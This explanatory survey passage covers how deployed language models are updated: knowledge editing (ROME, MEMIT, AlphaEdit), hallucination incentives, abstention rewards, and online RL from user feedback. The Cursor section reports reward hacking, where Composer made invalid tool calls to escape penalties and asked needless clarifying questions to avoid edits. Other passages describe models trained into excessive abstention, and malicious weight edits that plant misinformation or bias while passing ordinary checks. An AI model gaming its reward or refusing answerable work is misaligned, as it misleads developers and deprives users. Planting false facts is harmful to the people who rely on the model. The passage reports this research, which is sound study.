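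An update can also weaken methods that limit a model's errors by estimating its uncertainty. One such method, conformal prediction, uses reference questions with known answers to decide how many candidate answers a model must offer for the right one to be among them, say, 90% of the time. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, point out that this guarantee may fail after continued pretraining if users' questions cover a different mix of subjects than the reference questions. They estimate the new mix, adjust the reference questions to match it, and let the model abstain when its confidence or competence has changed sharply.

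## Editing single facts in the weights

Editing methods aim to replace one stored answer in the weights without changing the others. The best-known methods locate the weights that hold a fact and then alter them directly. A reliable method would let a developer correct a false answer without the forgetting that further training causes.

### Where a model keeps a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. They ran the model three times on the start of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first time, it predicted "Seattle". The second time, they added random noise to its representation of "Space Needle", which usually made the prediction wrong. The third time, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. If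 "Seattle" became likely again, that state carried information the model needed.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers accounted for far more of this effect than attention layers. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

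### ROME: replacing one stored value

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a key-value store. Given a subject's key $k$, the layer returns a value $v=Wk$ that carries information about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes its key $k_*$, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the subject remains a tower. Finally, ROME changes the matrix:

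$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The first bracket is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys of other subjects. Of all the changes that store the new fact exactly, this one causes the smallest total squared error on those keys.

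Suppose a key has two numbers and a value has one, with 0 meaning Seattle and 1 meaning Paris. The weights start at $(0,0)$, so the layer places every subject in Seattle. The Space Needle has the key $(1,1)$. Of 100 other subjects, 99 have the key $(1,0)$ and one has $(0,1)$, so $C$ has 99 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula gives new weights of $(0.01,\,0.99)$. The Space Needle's value is now $0.01+0.99=1$, which is Paris, and the 99 common subjects have barely moved, at 0.01. Without $C$, the weights would be $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and all 100 subjects would end up halfway to Paris. Including $C$ limits the total damage, but it can still let an individual fact change. In this example, the subject with the key $(0,1)$ now has a value of 0.99, so it has moved to Paris too.

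### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: many facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), can insert thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. It no longer requires each new fact to fit exactly. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), this is the main difference from ROME, and it allows a single formula to handle a whole batch:

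$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad R=V_1-WK_1$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change to the weights, $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, and $K_0$ holds a sample of old keys. The result trades off errors on new facts against errors on old ones.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argued that this compromise favours the new facts, so damage to the old ones builds up. Their method restricts changes to directions that the old keys do not use, known as the null space. A projection matrix $P$ removes everything else:

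$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1},\qquad \Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}}K_0=0$$

$K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, and the identity matrix $I$ keeps the change small. In the example above, if no other subject had the key $(0,1)$, AlphaEdit would alter only the second weight, and the outputs for the 99 common subjects would not change. Real networks rarely have a completely unused direction, so the method also treats barely used ones as free to change. Its guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only what a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts can represent.

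### How researchers test an edit

An edit should change every answer that depends on the fact and no others. Researchers use four main tests, shown here for the Space Needle edit.

| Test | Example | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The Space Needle is in the city of… | Paris |
| Paraphrase | Where would a tourist go to see the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Neighbouring facts | Pike Place Market is in the city of… | Seattle, as before |
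| Logical consequences | Which country is the Space Needle in? | France |

For the first three, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record contains a false statement to insert (for example, that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine), two paraphrases of it, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. They chose falsehoods because earlier tests often used answers to which the model already gave a high probability. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. A model choosing between the two at random would score about 50%.

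In separate single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME had a 100% success rate and scored 96.4% on paraphrases. On neighbouring facts, which an edit should leave unchanged, it scored 75.4%, against 78.1% for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also had a 100% success rate but scored 40.4% on neighbouring facts. ROME's edits worked in one direction only. After an edit placing the Space Needle in Paris, the model would need a second edit to name it as a Paris landmark.

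### Correcting real hallucinations

CounterFact measures whether an editing method can make a model replace a correct answer with a false one. Correcting a model's own errors is a different task, and older datasets measured it badly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that before any editing, Llama2-7B correctly answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three popular datasets.

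HalluEditBench therefore tests each model only on questions it had verifiably got wrong. The questions come from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and cover 26 topics. Each of three models gave more than 12,000 wrong answers, and the benchmark uses a sample of about 2,000 per model, so every model started at 0%. FT-M, a restricted form of fine-tuning that had scored nearly 100% on the older datasets, corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the models. MEMIT's score dropped similarly.

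Results were even worse on questions that depended on a corrected fact. For example, a model corrected about who OpenAI's chief scientist is should also answer correctly when asked where that person was born. Most editing methods left the models less accurate on these questions than before the edit. Placing the correct fact in the context window was the only approach that improved accuracy, and the gain was slight. This approach also did better than the weight-editing methods on the original questions, but the model changed its correct answer more easily when a user insisted it was wrong.

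In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspected that the usual editing tests had flaws in their scoring as well as their questions. Their QAEdit benchmark has 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They edited one fact at a time into Llama-2-7b-chat, using only questions it had answered incorrectly, and had another language model judge its complete answers. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% accuracy, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

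To find the cause, they changed the test conditions on 3,000 questions for Llama-3-8b. Each row in this table of success rates includes the changes from the rows above it. The WISE method stores edits in an added memory module.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
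| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| The answer ends where the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The usual test of an edited model gives it the correct preceding tokens each time it predicts the next token of the answer, so an early mistake cannot lead to others. The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. When the output was not cut off, edited models often gave the right name and then repeated it endlessly or added something false. Partial credit for matching tokens raised the scores further.

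GRACE, a method that stores corrections outside the original weights, had the best success scores in HalluEditBench but scored only 1.2% in the main QAEdit test. HalluEditBench measured success with the same question used for the edit. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, just adding task instructions before the question cut GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%. GRACE had learned an answer to a particular string of text, so the edit is of little use to people who word their questions differently.

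### Hundreds and thousands of edits

A deployed model would need continual corrections, each applied to weights that earlier edits have already changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that as ROME or MEMIT edits accumulated, the model slowly lost earlier edits and neighbouring facts, and eventually collapsed. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, ROME and MEMIT scored at most 0.2% after 1,000 successive edits. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but its scores on unrelated questions ranged from 0.4% to 20.4%.

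Fang and colleagues reported that AlphaEdit reached 98.9% success after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, but its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit**"*, confirmed these results and then made more edits. At 5,000 edits, success fell to between 48% and 49% in all four models, about what random choice would give. At 10,000, it was still that low in two models, while Llama 3 8B had partly recovered and GPT-J had almost fully recovered. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real.

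Llama 3 8B also lost general abilities. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and after about 5,000 edits it became much worse at distinguishing harmless requests from ones it should refuse. The method failed outright on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers have a different structure. Edited models wrote incoherent text even when their success scores were high, though a fault in the published code may be partly responsible.

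AlphaEdit may break down even sooner when facts are edited one at a time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied edits individually, whereas Suresh and Hariharan had used batches of 100. Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, but editing all 10,000 facts in one batch still worked. The failures therefore seem to come more from repeated updates than from the number of facts. Each update changes weights that have already drifted. The researchers proved that, in MEMIT's basic form, the worst-case size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. It grows logarithmically if the method also protects earlier edits.

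Their solution recalculates the answer for all the edits so far, starting from the original weights $W_0$:

$$W_j = W_0 + B_jA_j^{-1},\quad A_j=\lambda_1\sum_{i\le j}k_ik_i^\top+\lambda_2K_0K_0^\top,\quad B_j=\lambda_1\sum_{i\le j}r_ik_i^\top$$

Here $r_i$ is the gap between the target value for fact $i$ and the value the original weights give, while $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance new facts against old ones. Each edit only adds a term to the two running sums, so the system does not need to store every past edit. The result matches that of making all the edits in a single batch, and the bound on the weights no longer grows. The match is exact for one layer but can fail when a change in one layer alters the keys in the next.

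After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, success on CounterFact was still 91.3%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 70.5%, down only slightly from 72.5% after 1,000 edits. But the model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of paraphrases and kept its original answer to only 8.8% of unrelated prompts. Those two scores were already low after 1,000 edits, at 54.4% and 11.3%, so preventing collapse did not make the edits precise. The paraphrase score was much higher, at 84.5%, on ZsRE, an older question-answering dataset.

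Other groups have also delayed the collapse. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced it to damage in the few directions that dominate each weight matrix. Protecting those directions preserved much of the model's general ability over as many as 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the stability of two other editing methods, over the same number of edits, to a normalisation step. Removing that step caused immediate collapse. More demanding tests reveal problems much earlier. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well edited models follow instructions, and its proposed method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

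### Inserting falsehoods on purpose

An edit uses the same mathematics whether the new statement is true or false. CounterFact's success scores measure how well edits make a model adopt false statements, and Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that others could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias.

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) tested the threat from an attacker who can edit a model's weights and wants the change to go unnoticed. Editing could insert false claims about common knowledge and, less easily, about obscure subjects. Inserting a single biased sentence could also increase bias in the model's other answers. One edit left the model's general knowledge and reasoning almost unchanged. Similarly, a later benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), found that after ROME inserted misinformation into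 Llama3-8B-Instruct, none of four general scores fell by more than 1.3 points. A developer who checks only such scores would probably miss the attack.

Detectors can look for traces of the edit itself. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers on a model's internal states and output probabilities, and they reliably recognised edited facts across two models and four editing methods. But legitimate corrections leave traces too, so *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) tried to separate harmful edits from benign ones. Its best classifier still made errors in 13.82% of cases. If that rate applied equally to both kinds, a check of 1,000 edits, ten of them harmful, would catch about nine of the harmful edits and wrongly flag about 137 benign ones. *Position* (2025) also points out that the inspector has to know which facts to ask about. A buyer of an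 unfamiliar model may have no idea which ones to choose.

Only someone who has the weights can carry out such an attack directly, for instance by republishing an altered copy of an open model under a trustworthy name. However, ordinary users could do so indirectly if a chatbot's developer automatically turned reported mistakes into edits without screening the claims.

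## Rewarding correct answers and admitted uncertainty

Further training and editing can only supply facts that someone has collected, so a deployed model will still receive questions it can't answer. Whether it guesses or abstains depends largely on what its training rewarded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that later training then rewards guessing. Their peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. If they are right, developers can reduce hallucinations by changing what training rewards, without adding new facts.

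### Why pretraining leads to errors

The argument compares writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task by accepting statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If it judges badly, it must also write false statements:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is its error rate when judging an even mix of valid and false statements. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more likely statements and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining keeps this gap small because reducing it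 improves the model's predictions.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never read a person's birthday can't work it out. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues proved a limit based on the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

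where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If many birthdays appear only once in the text, many others are probably missing from it. And if the text usually gives a date instead of "I don't know", a model that imitates it will also give dates for people it has never read about.

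The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, each fact has only one possible wording, and no fact helps predict another. It also assumes that the training examples are a random sample and that users' questions come from the same mix. In further training, developers reword each new fact many times. This would bring the singleton rate to zero without teaching the model anything about other people, so the formula can't predict errors after such an update.

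The theory also does not cover falsehoods that a model learns correctly from false text. An earlier version had no separate notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating only if it produced statements absent from Wikipedia. The newer version separates true statements from false ones but assumes that the model learns only from true ones.

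Models also make errors about information that isn't rare. They often invent references to books and articles, even though these usually appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way models represent such information. The theorem applies only to models straight out of pretraining. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

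### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce these errors. But they compare the resulting models mainly by accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. If each correct answer earns one point, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave for an answer containing falsehoods.

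The researchers illustrated the effect with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from abstaining.

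### The scoring rule

A test can discourage guessing by charging for errors. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence the developer wants before the model answers. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, answering has a positive expected score exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$:

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \iff p(1-t)>(1-p)\,t \iff p>t$$

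At $t=0.75$, an error loses 3 points. (This is misprinted as 2 in the 2025 preprint, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$, so the model should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is $0.9-0.1\times3=0.6$, so it should answer.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams and statistics. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should include the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. The same model could then guess in a pub quiz but decline to answer a question about a drug dose. They acknowledge that real users rarely say how costly a mistake would be. The rule also doesn't cover hedged answers such as "probably 1987, but check".

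### Hallucination rates in leading models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models. In the table, a hallucination is any incorrect answer. The percentages are of all questions and may be off by a percentage point because they are calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show results with a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

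| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The ranking depends on the definition. Gemini gave the fewest wrong answers overall because it got the most right, but when it failed to give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a wrong answer in only about half of such cases. The questions are obscure, such as one asking when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president, so error rates in everyday use may be quite different. Newer models have since replaced all four.

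The check cut errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved scores at every penalty. Stating the rule also helped on its own, raising GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 when the penalty was 1 point per error. But the models were too confident for instructions alone to solve the problem. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

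### Training with the rule

Developers can instead use the rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which corresponds to $t=0.5$. Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

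Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$. Training makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the model abstains once and answers wrongly once, a reward of −1 for everything except a correct answer gives both responses an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the abstention has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer has −1. If the other response had been correct, the abstention would have had an advantage of −1, so the same reward also discourages needless abstention.

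The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, with retrieved documents in the context window. The table gives percentages of the test questions.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told to abstain if unsure | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for questions it always got wrong | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
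| Reward for correct answers only | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

TruthRL more than halved the errors and was still more accurate than the original model, but it was 3.7 points less accurate than training that rewarded only correct answers. Across four benchmarks, this gap averaged 7.8 points. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while some other methods were wrong nearly every time.

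Changing the reward for abstaining moves the model along this trade-off. With half a point for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward only when the model is more than 75% confident. This reduced errors to 15.8%, but also reduced correct answers to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues concluded that a neutral reward works best, but they measured success as accuracy minus errors, which is the same scoring rule as the neutral reward. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the more cautious model scores higher, by about 52 to 49. Developers therefore have to decide how harmful an error is before they can say which model is better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, mainly in larger models.

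### Rewards checked against evidence

TruthRL needs questions with known answers. For open requests, such as a biography or travel advice, a program can compare the response with retrieved documents. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training request. During training, a second language model compared each response with the most relevant passages. The reward was 1 if the second model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. An admission of uncertainty also received 1.

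In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B answered without any documents in its context window. In long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly because the model left out false claims. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure subjects, and on 27.5% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Abstaining also reduced correct answers, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the researchers made the model answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so it still had the knowledge and had been abstaining on some questions it could answer. Its scores for mathematics, reasoning and programming also stayed about the same.

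This reward gives outsiders another way to influence the training of a system that keeps learning. The checker treats retrieved pages as reliable, so a false page could make a true answer score 0. It also checks only for contradictions, so an invented detail that no page mentions would pass.

### Answers that satisfy the checker

Training increases whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the developer wants. Chen and colleagues also tried VeriScore, which rewards a response according to how many of its claims the documents support. It reduced false claims nearly as much as the all-or-nothing reward did, but the model learned to write safe generalities and to add true statements barely related to the question. A language model used to judge overall quality rated the model's answers above a reference 42.2% of the time after training with VeriScore, down from 54.7% before training.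 With the all-or-nothing reward, the figure was 53.9%.

The all-or-nothing reward could also be exploited. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, training produced very short answers, which contain few errors because they make few claims. Tripling the penalty prevented this. When the checker instead rated accuracy from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's bias toward certain writing styles.

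Judges that rate overall quality can be worse. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale, and training on these scores increased false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. None of these rewards directly addresses misleading output. The flattering advice about the friend's restaurant contained no false statement, so a checker looking for contradictions would give it the highest score.

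### Models that stop answering

A penalty for errors can also make a model abstain far too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used TruthRL's reward to retrain Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The table gives percentages on that benchmark.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told to abstain if unsure | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
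| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

After training with TruthRL's reward, Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 11.9% of questions correctly, down from 23.0%, and abstained on 83.0%. These results come from a paper proposing a competing method. Wei and colleagues, who introduced TruthRL, trained on different questions and reported much smaller drops in accuracy.

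Early in training, most of the groups of sampled responses that affect how often a model abstains contain errors and abstentions but no correct answer. Abstaining always earns the highest reward in these groups, so the model may learn to abstain before it learns to answer correctly. If it abstains every time, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. KARL avoids this by first training partly on a reward for correct answers alone. It also rewards abstention only if none of the sampled responses is correct, and otherwise penalises it as heavily as an error.

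KARL recovered some of the lost answers, but its rate of correct answers was still 13.6 points lower than that of the model rewarded for accuracy alone. Its test of a model's knowledge is also easy to pass by luck. On a question with four options, eight random guesses would include the right one about 90% of the time, and KARL would then penalise the model for answering "I don't know".

Developers usually expect the penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent such a collapse. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why it may not. Suppose the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is an internal score and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. Training then changes $v$ in proportion to

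$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big],\qquad \sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))$$

where $m$ is the expected score from answering, $v_0$ is the original value of $v$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the model falls silent, the pull back towards its old behaviour fades along with the reward for answering.

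If each question had its own tendency to answer, $v$, the model would settle close to the right threshold. But questions share part of this tendency, so many hard questions can also stop the model from answering easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the model appears to be improving. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, training stopped the model from answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps. A larger model later began answering again, though in only one run. The proofs cover simplified models, not ordinary transformers.

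GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty size the developer chose. If a group contains one wrong answer and seven abstentions, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 9 points. One correct answer among seven abstentions gets about +2.6. When the model rarely answers, a rule intended to require 75% confidence therefore requires only 50%.

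Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence $c$. The model receives a reward of $1-(Y-c)^2$ for its reported confidence, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a separate reward for correct answers. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 gives an average confidence reward of 0.76, while reporting 1 gives 0.60. The deployed system then withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, so a hospital and a quiz app could use the same weights with different thresholds.

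*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) still rewards abstention, but adjusts the reward for models that search for information. Before this training, it estimates how likely the model is to answer each question correctly, and it gives a smaller reward for abstaining on easier questions. The reward for abstaining falls further if the model abstains too often, and rises if it abstains too rarely. A model that keeps learning would need new estimates after each update. Wei and colleagues found that adding fixed labels for which questions the model could answer slightly lowered TruthRL's overall score, and suspected that the labels had gone out of date during training.

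### How much incentives explain

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that transformers complete patterns whether or not the result is true, so incentives affect only the surface form of hallucination. On this view, a model needs an external system to check its statements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits guarantee some hallucination and that rewarding confident answers adds to it.

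The training results count against the claim that incentives have only a superficial effect. TruthRL kept the same architecture, changed the reward, and more than halved the errors. But the model learned to abstain on most questions it couldn't answer rather than to answer them, and it still got some wrong. Retrieved documents didn't eliminate errors either. They raised the TruthRL version of Llama's correct answers on CRAG from 38.7% to 56.6%, but errors also rose from 16.3% to 19.4%. Retrieved documents are a much weaker safeguard than the strict checking system the critics propose.

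The claim about leaderboards has the least support. Kalai and colleagues showed that common benchmarks favour guessing and that different scoring would favour a simple remedy. They did not show that any developer had rejected a more honest model because of its score, or that new leaderboards would change which models companies release.

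## Learning from users' reactions

The rewards in the previous section depended on answer keys or retrieved documents, which developers have to collect and cover only some questions. Users already react to a model's answers by accepting, ignoring or rewriting them, complaining, or clicking a thumbs-up, and developers can turn any of these reactions into training data. The model then learns from the questions people actually ask. But a reaction shows only what the user thought of the answer, and people often ask about things they don't know, so they may not notice when an answer is wrong.

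### Cursor's live training loops

The code editor Cursor contains two models that the company trains on users' reactions. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. This is the scoring rule from the previous section with $t=0.25$, except that every score is multiplied by 0.75 and acceptance replaces correctness. The model should therefore show a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible further edits elsewhere in the code.

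The training needs on-policy data, which means reactions to the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28$ is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of use. Users would therefore have rejected nearly all the suggestions that the new model no longer made.

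Composer, the other model, carries out larger tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an update loop that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse, so a user may get several versions in one day.

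Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different groups of users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates or margins of error.

Composer also found two ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the task, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed a steep drop in how often the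 model edited code. This resembles the excessive abstention described in the previous section, although here the model avoided the task by asking questions that seemed polite.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users, who complain when the work doesn't get done, than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. This holds for failures that a programmer notices. But the published figures, which come from the company that sells the product, measure whether people kept and liked the code, so a false explanation next to working code would not affect them.

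Accepting a suggestion is also a weak sign that it was right, because the user may correct it a minute later. Tencent's system, which Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Echo*, therefore learns from the code the user ends up with. It records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the user moves on, and treats whatever is then between those two pieces of text as the correct answer. Another language model trims this to a suitable length, and further checks remove passwords, malicious patterns and broken code. The core of the method was ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 such examples.

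Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent's own programmers and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users. The model made suggestions too rarely when it was trained on too many examples where the right response was to suggest nothing, so the researchers kept these to about one for every ten others. They also warn that a programmer's final code may be a hasty compromise, which the model would learn as if it were the best solution.

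### Learning from follow-up messages

Most chatbot users never click a rating button, but many reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on these replies by self-distillation. The method is similar to the earlier example in which the teacher had read an article, except that here the teacher reads the user's next message instead.

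Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, the model writes a full sentence, and the user objects. The researchers give the same model the original question together with the objection, and measure how likely it now finds each token of its first answer:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

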